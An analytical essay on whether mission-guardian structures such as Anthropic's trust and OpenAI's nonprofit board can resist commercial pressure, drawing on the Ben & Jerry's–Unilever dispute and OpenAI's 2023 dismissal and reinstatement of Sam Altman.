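Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, thinks even a perfectly drafted contract would not protect a company's mission from the competition for capital. In a 2023 article, which Matteo Gatti reviewed for Jotwell, Tallarita argued that a company that had bound itself not to pursue profit would attract less money than rivals that left the matter vague. If he is right, the industry would drift toward profit even if every board stayed faithful to its mission, because the most faithful companies would be the smallest.

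### Suppliers who own shares

Few companies can provide the computing power that a leading AI developer needs, and some of them are also investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports a widespread belief that cloud computing credits made up much of Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work. Microsoft later gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board because of antitrust concerns, but this did not reduce OpenAI's need for servers.

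Weiss points out that these investors often want something other than a return on their shares, such as early access to new models or more cloud computing sales. This is one reason he doubts that limits on investors' profits do much good. OpenAI's early investors agreed to a cap of a hundred times their investment. At that multiple, the cap on Microsoft's $13 billion would have been $1.3 trillion. Even a much lower cap would have left Microsoft free to profit from selling computing power.

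A supplier can influence a board without threatening anyone. Directors considering a delay may worry about the supplier's own launch plans, or about how much computing power the company will get next year. They could easily spend longer on these subjects than on the people at risk, and for good business reasons. A company with several suppliers depends less on any one of them. Anthropic gets computing power from both Amazon and Google, so neither could paralyse it as easily as Microsoft could once have paralysed OpenAI.

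### Employees and founders who can leave

Start-ups pay scarce experts partly in shares because they usually can't afford to pay them entirely in cash and banks are reluctant to lend to start-ups. Employees with fixed salaries have a reason to dislike risky strategies, since losses can lead to layoffs. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that shares offset this risk with the chance of a huge gain, and that skilled AI developers have less to fear from layoffs anyway because they can quickly find other work.

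Employees at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a board decision that frightens buyers away may directly cost them money. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees sold shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth roughly $2.8 million.

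After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, almost all of the company's employees threatened to quit, and the board took him back within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes much of the revolt to the value of the employees' shares, but concedes that this is speculative. Some employees may have been loyal to Altman or angry at how the board had behaved, and a threat made for those reasons would have been just as hard to resist.

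Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. According to Jotwell, Tallarita saw this as close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A charter binds a company but not its researchers, who can take what they know to a company with a different charter.

Founders have even more of this power. Weiss cites research showing that early investors pay close attention to the founding team, and a company whose founder leaves may look to them like an "empty shell". A founder who threatens to resign over safety policy can therefore put as much pressure on a board as an investor who threatens to withhold money. Founders also tend to know more about the product than the guardians, so a board may depend on a founder for the information it would need to overrule them. A director who thinks a release is unsafe would have to decide whether it is unsafe enough to risk losing the chief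 executive.

Fried and Reiter argue that an override mechanism also makes guardians more likely to do too little. Their argument is about investors, but at Anthropic it applies at least as well to the founders and staff, who together may be able to overrule the trust and would be harder to replace than investors.

### Missions too vague to reward

Lucian Bebchuk and Tallarita, whose argument Fried and Reiter summarise, think that directors put shareholders first because of how companies appoint and pay them. A trust can change who appoints them, but designing pay that rewards them for benefiting humanity is much harder, because there is no agreed way to measure that benefit.

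*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving employees and executives more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Whoever measured safety would then have a lot of influence over pay. Share awards also typically depend on about three years of performance, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Companies have similarly tied executive pay to environmental and social targets, and researchers found that executives nearly always met them.

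Results are a poor guide to whether a board chose well. In the invented example, there is a 95% chance that no disaster follows an immediate release, so nineteen out of twenty boards that took this risk would seem to have been right. A board that gave up $3 billion in sales to reduce the risk would seem to have wasted the money. Directors could therefore conclude from experience that the safety team worries too much, even if no investor put pressure on them.

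A vague mission also gives directors room to treat the company's survival as part of it. Gad Weiss and Page Hedley disagreed about this on a podcast, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). Weiss said that the first part of OpenAI's mission was to build artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and that anyone who wants to do this must accept some control by investors and Altman. Hedley, who was at OpenAI when it first created a for-profit arm, replied that the mission was to make sure that the technology is safe and benefits everyone, whoever builds it. He noted that OpenAI's charter commits it, in some circumstances, to stop competing with another organisation and help it instead.

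On Weiss's reading, anything that threatens the company also threatens the mission, so directors can give way to investors with a clear conscience. On Hedley's reading, directors would have to ask whether humanity needs this particular company to win.

Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, object to combining for-profit and nonprofit structures at all. Their main concern is AI as a source of public knowledge. They argue that for-profit companies grow easily but may let the quality of that knowledge decline, while nonprofits protect their missions but struggle to raise capital. In their view, hybrids such as OpenAI have the weaknesses of both without their strengths, partly because nobody can effectively hold them to their public commitments.

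Fried and Reiter also quote the claim that directors appointed to serve the public usually have influence that is "largely symbolic". That seems too strong for Anthropic, where the trust can elect four of the seven directors. But those directors' votes matter little if they never feel able to vote against the people the company depends on. Weiss has suggested that such structures might be better understood as "PR instruments", which advertise a commitment to safety without enforcing it.

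### Founder votes and cash reserves

After Anthropic filed to go public, Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, discussed with Tallarita what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. One possible answer is to give the founders voting control. According to The Information, Anthropic prepared extra votes for its founders partly to insulate them from outside shareholders. With 50.1% of general votes, the founders have little reason to fear the bidder in the theory of Hart and Zingales, who list unequal voting rights among the possible remedies for drift.

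The way Anthropic introduced these votes also counts slightly against the idea that investors hold the real power. As The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, and the founders had their special share when the company listed. One might expect investors with firm control of the company to have refused, but these investors would soon be able to sell their shares on a public market and may not have cared much about votes. Founder control also doesn't stop a supplier from withholding computing power or researchers from leaving, and founders with billions of dollars in shares may feel commercial pressure themselves.

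Cash helps protect a company against more of these mechanisms. If investors gain leverage as a company's money runs out, as Weiss argues, a company with large reserves should be able to resist them. Anthropic and its existing stockholders sold about $94 billion of shares in the November offering, although the company received only part of that. A listed company can also sell new shares to thousands of buyers, so no single investor can block its next round of funding. With enough cash, it could pay employees more in salary and less in shares.

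*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests raising some of this cash through unusual kinds of debt. A company would not have to repay one kind if it met its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, reducing existing owners' stakes. Finding enough people willing to lend on such terms would be difficult. Reserves also protect a board only while it is free to use them to cover the company's costs as it waits. A company that has already promised its cash to chip makers and data centres may have much less freedom than its bank balance suggests.

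Weiss also questions whether investors want drift, since careful attention to safety will often be good business. Hedley accepted that investors' interests overlap a great deal with the public's, but said the structure exists for the cases where they don't. He gave an invented example in which investors want a release next week and the board needs two more months to finish testing. The interests conflict in this example because even patient investors with perfect information would lose money by waiting.

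### What would count against the argument

If a board delays a model, people who believe in drift can say the delay must have been profitable. Defenders of the structure can cite Weiss's example to argue that a board that gave in to commercial pressure did what was best for society. Observers can learn from a decision only if they know how much pressure the board was under and how much a delay was expected to cost.

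It would be good evidence against drift if the board of a company short of cash delayed a valuable release over the objections of a major supplier and many employees, and the company then kept its staff and raised money on ordinary terms. A similar delay by a rich company with no close rival would be much weaker evidence. If staged funding causes drift, we would expect boards to concede more on safety shortly before funding rounds and employee share sales than at other times. If they don't, that mechanism is probably weaker than Weiss suggests.

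Comparisons with companies that have no guardians would best test the drift argument. If boards chosen by guardians regularly wait longer than other boards under the same pressure, the argument is wrong, or at least exaggerated. If they wait no longer, either pressure has defeated the guardians or the directors would have made the same choices without guardians. Board minutes could help separate these explanations, but companies rarely publish them. Weiss also warns that OpenAI and Anthropic are too small a sample to separate the effects of their structures from those of everything else unusual about them.

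## The argument that mission guardians can harm investors and mission together

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, accept that mission guardians may do too little in the face of commercial pressure, but argue that they may also do too much. They say guardians can cost investors a fortune and still leave the mission worse off than if they had done nothing. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company where they think it first happened.

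### Why guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter doubt founders' belief that the guardians they appoint can stand in for society, because society can't instruct, pay or dismiss guardians. They call guardians "agents without principals". Unlike directors, who can lose their seats if they waste investors' money, guardians choose their own successors. The company can't easily use pay to correct for this, because the mission is hard to measure.

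Ben & Jerry's founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, controlled the company while its shares traded publicly, and they were its largest shareholders. Fried and Reiter point out that the founders had reason to back a political cause only if it raised profits or if they valued it more than their own share of the lost profits. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company and wants to support a cause that will cost it $50 million. The founder's share of that cost is $5 million, so the cause has to be worth at least that much to the founder. A guardian with no shares bears none of the cost, so even a mild attachment to the cause could be reason enough to support it.

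The same indifference to profit would let a guardian accept the $2.6 billion loss in the invented example to spare outsiders $4 billion of harm. Investors therefore depend on the guardian's judgment about which sacrifices are worthwhile, and they can't replace one who judges poorly. Fried also sees a drawback when nothing goes wrong. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that needing the agreement of a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

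Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a loss to investors doesn't prove that guardians have failed, because guardians exist partly to accept such losses for the sake of the mission. Their argument therefore depends on showing that the mission suffered too.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Cohen and Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, and several companies wanted to buy it. In a court filing published by the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), the independent directors' side says that Unilever, the consumer goods group, told its chief counsel to devise a governance structure that would set its bid apart. If so, Unilever accepted mission guardians as a concession to help it win the deal.

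Under the 2000 agreement, Unilever became the sole shareholder of Ben & Jerry's, controlled its finances and operations, and appointed its chief executive. An eleven-member board took charge of the social mission, the brand and charitable giving. Unilever filled two seats, and the nine independent directors elected one another and their successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could have one of them removed. The board could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably thought would damage the brand's essential integrity.

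For two decades, Unilever and the independent directors settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. The directors sometimes considered suing, but the public saw mainly ice cream flavours that supported progressive causes.

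From about 2014, activists pressed the board to end sales in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967, including the West Bank. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit active on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, became chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, its Israeli manufacturer, when it expired at the end of 2022.

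Israeli law prevented Zinger from refusing to sell in the settlements while selling elsewhere in Israel. Fried and Reiter conclude that the company could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the mission covered the decision. Fried and Reiter think it did not, because the company listed priorities such as sustainability, charity and opposition to genetically modified ingredients, and its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". In a later complaint against Unilever, Ben & Jerry's described the decision as consistent with decades of support for peace and human rights. Both sides could cite the agreement, which allowed the mission to evolve as long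 as it stayed consistent with its history.

More than thirty American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. Zinger, a licensee who was about to lose his contract, sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by making him an owner, with everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

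The board sued Unilever in July 2022, settled in December, and sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and suppressed the board's statements. Unilever denied this. In 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation after a dispute over an audit, then spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a retroactive nine-year term limit that forced out Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

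In August 2026 federal judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the second suit and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, though they could challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Days later the company named three new independent directors. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the appointments were improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement.

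These events complicate the claim that the directors answered to nobody. Fried and Reiter, writing before the ruling, replied that the legality of the term limit was in dispute and that for more than four years everyone had acted as if Unilever could not remove the directors. That explains why the conflict lasted so long. But Castel described the board's powers as "limited and outlined exhaustively" (quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026), and guardians who can't go to court on the company's behalf are less secure than they appear.

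### What the market losses show

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever very quickly lost almost $10 billion of stock market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Fried and Reiter mention that Unilever also published disappointing results that week, so the size of the fall isn't a measure of how much the guardians cost investors.

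The daily prices, from Glancy Law's *Unilever PLC*, help to separate the two. The source is a law firm's page inviting investors to join a suit over the losses. The last column shows how much value a company worth $150 billion, roughly Unilever's value before the falls, would lose in each fall.

| Date in 2021 | News | Change in US-listed shares | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Ben & Jerry's announces its decision | −1.0% | $1.5 billion |
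| 22 July | Unilever publishes half-year results; CNBC reports that Texas and Florida are reviewing the decision under their boycott laws | −5.4% | $8.1 billion |

About five-sixths of the combined loss came on the day of the results. Unilever warned that morning that commodity costs would hold its operating margin "about flat" for the year, after previously forecasting a slight rise. Reuters' *Inflation Worries Overshadow Unilever's Strong First Half, Hit Shares* (2021) and Mellor's *Unilever is adding a new ingredient to its ice cream* (2021) both linked the fall to that warning. Mellor's article also reported that the shares were already down about 5.6% by midday in Europe, before New York opened. The headline of the article that Fried and Reiter cite for the size of the fall also attributes it to commodity prices.

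Economists usually handle this problem with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, use that to calculate its expected return on the day of the news, and subtract the expected return from the actual one. If Unilever normally moved in line with the market and the market also fell by 1% on 19 July, the estimated effect of the announcement would be zero. Fried and Reiter, Gioino and the law firm all give unadjusted figures.

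Adjusting for the market would still not separate the effects of the results and the political news on 22 July, because they arrived together. The first day's $1.5 billion is easier to interpret, but it could be too low if investors had not yet foreseen how the states would react, or too high if the whole market fell.

The states' sales probably account for little of the larger figures. Gioino puts them at almost $1 billion in total, less than 1% of Unilever's value, and other investors bought the shares. The share price also recovered. It was 4,067 pence in London on the day of the results, according to City A.M.'s *Unilever hit by rising commodity prices despite positive sales growth*, and Hunter (2022), in *Unilever shares above £40 for first time since 2021*, reported that it was back above 4,000 pence a year later. The recovery makes it hard to treat $20 billion or more as a permanent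 loss caused by the guardians, though it doesn't prove that the dispute was harmless, because by then Unilever had raised its prices sharply and settled with Zinger.

A Michigan pension fund sued Unilever for failing to disclose the 2020 resolution. The judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the fund had not adequately alleged scienter, meaning that executives knowingly or recklessly misled investors (The D&O Diary, 2023). She therefore did not have to decide what caused the share price to fall.

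Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in 2022. They cite a headline linking this to a failed deal involving the drug company GSK and the arrival of Nelson Peltz, an activist investor. Peltz had urged Jope to end the boycott, so the dispute may have contributed to Jope's retirement, but he had other troubles.

Unilever did suffer some harms that don't depend on the share price, including years of litigation, hostile attention from politicians and the settlement payments. But *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (BakeryandSnacks, 2026) reports that a group of Magnum's shareholders has asked how the company will preserve the independence of Ben & Jerry's board, arguing that the conflict endangers the brand's value. Some investors evidently think guardians add to the value of their investment.

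### Whether the mission suffered too

The directors tried to end sales in the territories and instead made them permanent. Fried and Reiter treat this as the clearest sign of failure. But if the board had done nothing, Zinger would probably have kept his licence and gone on selling the same ice cream there. The loss to the mission was the chance that a future board might end those sales.

It also gained something. Zinger did not receive the English versions of the trademarks. In the December 2022 settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose in consultation with the company. It later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or support the farmers who grow them. The parties are still in court over whether Unilever kept these promises. Fried and Reiter count the payments among the costs that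 guardians imposed on investors, but the directors would count them as achievements. Fried and Reiter also suggest in a footnote that the directors may have cared more about "taking a stand" than about succeeding, in which case they got at least part of what they wanted.

The directors had enough authority to start the dispute, but they lost largely because Unilever controlled everything outside their remit, including the power to settle with Zinger. Giving guardians more power wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because formal power doesn't guarantee the cooperation of employees. In Fried and Reiter's second example, OpenAI's directors had full formal control in 2023 but still had to take Sam Altman back when the staff threatened to leave.

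Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers, but he doesn't identify the dispute or the side that engaged him. The disclosure is a reason to treat the paper's interpretations with care, such as the view that the decision fell outside the company's mission, but it doesn't undermine the documented chronology.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

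Self-appointed people have controlled other large companies without this kind of trouble. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and its trustees choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. Investors can buy shares in both companies but can't remove the people who control them.

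Fried and Reiter attribute the difference to the guardians' purposes. At Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the company's profits fund the mission. Hershey's trustees have to support a school that depends on income from the chocolate business, so they would breach their duty if they let Hershey's directors sacrifice profits for some other cause. The directors also have to put stockholders first, because Hershey is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Novo Nordisk's foundation exists partly to give the company a stable basis for its business. Its other purposes, such as medical research and diabetes care in hospitals, need money from the company.

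Fried and Reiter accept that the fit is imperfect, since Hershey's directors may follow the trustees' personal preferences. But the trustees at least have a purpose they can be judged against. It is easier to establish whether a school has the money it needs than whether a decision benefited humanity, which people can argue about indefinitely.

This kind of guardian would offer little protection from a dangerous AI model. If a school's trust owned a quarter of the company in the invented example, the testing delay would cost it $0.65 billion, and the school would gain nothing from the $4 billion of harm avoided elsewhere, so its trustees ought to want the model released. They have no serious conflict with investors because both are pursuing the same thing. The OpenAI Foundation falls between the two kinds of guardian, since it owns about a quarter of the business but has to serve humanity.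 Fried and Reiter concede that its financial stake may make its directors less willing to sacrifice profit.

The comparison suggests that one way to reduce the risk without making guardians easier to remove is to give them a narrower job. Guardians who could delay a model only if it failed specified safety tests would have less room to pursue causes of their own, but also less room to act on a danger the tests had missed.

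### The case for an override mechanism

Fried and Reiter prefer a different remedy, which is to let a large enough majority of investors end the guardians' powers. They call such guardians "partly insulated", and call guardians "fully insulated" if investors have no way to end their powers. They regard Anthropic's override mechanism as the most important reason Anthropic is less likely than OpenAI to suffer a crisis like Ben & Jerry's.

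They expect the mechanism to work mainly as a threat. Guardians who know that investors can dismiss them should avoid decisions that nearly all investors would find unreasonable, so investors should rarely have to act. The supermajority requirement prevents a few impatient shareholders from removing guardians over an ordinary disagreement.

The drawback is that the override weakens guardians when protecting the public is most expensive. Suppose investors would use it whenever a delay cost them more than $10 billion. The first row below is the delay from the invented example, and the other two are new.

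| Guardians' decision | Cost to stockholders | Harm outsiders avoid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of extra testing | $2.6 billion | $4 billion | Delay stands |
| A long delay over a minor risk | $20 billion | $1 billion | Investors override |
| A long delay over a grave risk | $20 billion | $100 billion | Investors override |

The override protects investors from a foolish delay, but it also blocks the most valuable one, because both cost stockholders the same amount. Raising the threshold to $30 billion would allow both delays.

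Fried and Reiter answer that investors would not behave so mechanically. They think a supermajority is unlikely to object strongly when humanity is really at risk, and that investors who did object might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. This is plausible when the danger is obvious. But guardians will often have to act on a disputed estimate, such as a 5% chance of disaster, and investors with $20 billion at stake will have a financial incentive to believe the experts who put the chance at 0.5%.

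Who holds the override also matters. Fried and Reiter, writing before Anthropic's prospectus, described it as a mechanism that investors could use. They noticed that founders willing to sacrifice profits could block it, but presumed that new share issues would dilute the founders' stakes. The founders' special share has since kept their voting power from shrinking, so outside investors apparently can't use the override without them. Outside investors still benefit if the founders object to the same decisions, which might happen often because the founders own so much stock.

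It also matters whether an override replaces the guardians or abolishes their role. After a bad decision, investors might only need to remove the people responsible. But if investors choose the replacements, the new guardians may learn not to resist them. This concern is part of Cohen's complaint about the new directors at Ben & Jerry's. As a compromise, a supermajority could dismiss guardians and an independent body could appoint their successors.

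No one has yet used Anthropic's override, and Fried told Gioino that the structure remains untested. A long period without conflict at Anthropic would be only weak evidence that the override works, because the trustees might simply have been sensible or never have tried to stop anything. Fried and Reiter say they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis.

### Three companies and an ice cream brand

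Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. They exclude Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, which have mission-driven bodies in control but no outside investors to harm. The exclusions are reasonable, but two failures out of three is a weak basis for predicting the next case. The record looks milder when measured by time, since the three companies had two major crises in a combined total of about 35 years with guardians, as of May 2026.

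Ordinary boards also make ruinous decisions, and the paper has no comparison group to show how often. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors who answered to people with money at risk. But according to Ben & Jerry's complaint, the 2020 vote to end sales in the settlements was unanimous, with Unilever's own appointee in favor. If so, a director who answered to the investor either failed to see the danger or thought it acceptable.

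Ben & Jerry's is also an imperfect model for an AI company. Unilever's troubles arose because customers, politicians and state pension funds reacted to the brand's position on a bitter political conflict. A delay for safety testing is much less likely to provoke a boycott. But Ben & Jerry's was one of many Unilever brands, while guardians at an AI company may control nearly everything it sells, so a mistake could cost investors a far larger share of their money.

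The possible benefits differ even more, because nothing the Ben & Jerry's board could do compares with preventing a $100 billion disaster. The case is therefore more informative about how guardians can misjudge their power than about whether having them is worth the risk. Fried and Reiter seem to agree. They accept that AI could seriously threaten humanity and that government has limited ability to regulate it, and they say they don't know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society.

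They do doubt that guardians at one or two companies can achieve much, because rivals will take up whatever those companies abandon. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model during the three months of testing, outsiders might gain almost nothing from a delay that cost stockholders $2.6 billion or more. This objection applies to any company that is cautious on its own, whoever chooses its directors. It is weaker if the company is well ahead of its rivals, or if they adopt the tests it develops.

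Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's present guardians to cause little conflict in the short run. They think the danger grows over decades, as new people take over and circumstances change, since nobody in 2000 expected Ben & Jerry's board to fight its owner over the West Bank. That is a fair warning to anyone designing a permanent institution, but it also makes their theory hard to test. Ben & Jerry's had twenty quiet years before its crisis, so a quiet decade at OpenAI or Anthropic would also fit the theory.

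## OpenAI's board from the 2023 dismissal to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's directors started with far more power than Ben & Jerry's directors, who had a narrow remit and an owner that controlled everything outside it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 its board moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that it could take investors' money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary completely. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors seem to have had no obligation except to the mission, and each investor received a notice suggesting that they view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and most of them were leaving the board.

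### The dismissal and the reversal

On the morning of 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, helped run the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. None of the three owned shares in OpenAI. At noon, Sutskever and the outside directors told Altman on a video call that he had lost his job and his board seat. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned in protest.

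Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but it learned of the decision only moments beforehand. It publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI, but Fried and Reiter recount that it privately pressed the board to reinstate Altman, and that Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return. OpenAI's senior managers sided with Altman too. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

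Sutskever attributed that reply to Toner in sworn testimony in October 2025. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but didn't think OpenAI was in them. Her reply was legally reasonable, because a charity's directors serve its purpose, which may sometimes require them to give up a business. But the board needed the cooperation of the executives she was speaking to, and they had just heard that it might be willing to lose the company.

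On 19 November the directors chose Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to run OpenAI. They told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it with colleagues to lead a new AI research team. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had first picked as interim chief executive. On 21 November the board agreed to Altman's return, and every director except D'Angelo stepped down. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

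### Candour, oversight or safety?

In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and that this made it harder for the directors to carry out their responsibilities. OpenAI repeated its mission and the board's commitment to it, but did not allege that any product was unsafe.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary of findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that the previous board's announcement had given its reasons accurately and that the directors had acted within their discretion,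 but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to dismiss him. It also found that they had hurried, had given important stakeholders no warning and had not let Altman respond.

Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed (OODA Loop, 2024). OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full report. The firm's client was a committee of the new board, which had to decide whether to keep Altman. This calls for some caution about the finding on safety, though a report written simply to please the client would probably have been harsher on the old directors.

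More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Toner testified by video about why she had voted to remove Altman. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her reasons: concerns about his honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and complaints about his management from two senior executives.

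Toner also testified that management had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that the directors found out from social media, while Slashdot reports that Toner found out when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In either account, the directors learned by chance about the most important product of a charity that existed to guide AI.

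McCauley's recorded testimony was similar. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. The directors had come to doubt what Altman told them and whether they were really overseeing the for-profit business, at a time when McCauley expected the stakes for AI safety to become much higher.

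Her account helps explain how safety could matter to the directors even if, as WilmerHale found, no safety dispute led to the dismissal. If a chief executive tells the board that a new model has passed its safety review and the directors can't believe it, they can't tell whether they should stop the release, so their power to stop it is of little use. They could reasonably find that intolerable even without evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

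Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, said that if this was true, the board could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

The same allegation shows a weakness in the directors' case. At their request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of persistent lying and included the GPT-4 Turbo episode. He admitted under oath that he had got the story from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also admitted that he had not checked the story with Kwon, whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He had not shown the memo to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions. This secrecy may have made the dismissal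 possible, but it also meant nobody had challenged the evidence before the directors acted on it.

Later testimony supported some of the evidence. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal. But he called the board's process rushed and blamed its inexperience.

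In 2026, Toner and McCauley presented the dismissal mainly as a decision about whether they could oversee the company. They could not do so without candour, and they thought oversight so important because of the mission. As former directors they have an interest in defending their decision, and Musk's lawyers used their testimony to attack OpenAI, but their explanation closely matches the one the board gave on the day of the dismissal, before anyone knew how it would end.

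The jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

### Why the directors lost

People who think mission guardians work can cite the dismissal as evidence. A board whose three outside directors held no shares removed a chief executive whom the investors badly wanted to keep, and resisted them for several days. On this view, the board failed because it acted hastily and secretly, and a more experienced board with the same powers might have succeeded. WilmerHale's criticisms of the process give this view some support.

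The reversal is easier to explain by commercial pressure than by legal power. No investor could legally overrule the directors, and no court did. The directors gave in after about nine-tenths of the staff, too many to replace, threatened to leave. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible.

The testimony suggests that employees who signed the letter were not only protecting the value of their shares. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, was among them. According to trial coverage carried by SarkariForms, she signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own shares that weekend. Murati signed despite her doubts about Altman's honesty.

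Campbell's reasoning resembles Weiss's example of a guardian who gives in because closing the company would be worse for society. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made Altman's return seem the safest outcome, so people who cared about the mission had a reason to want him back even if they agreed with some of the directors' complaints.

Fried and Reiter think the mission guardians did too much here, because the directors put investors' interests at risk and set back their own mission. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and researchers with a reputation for caring about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, later founded rival companies. Gioino reports that neither company adopted mission guardians. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones, and that OpenAI decided in 2024 to dissolve two teams working on long-term safety.

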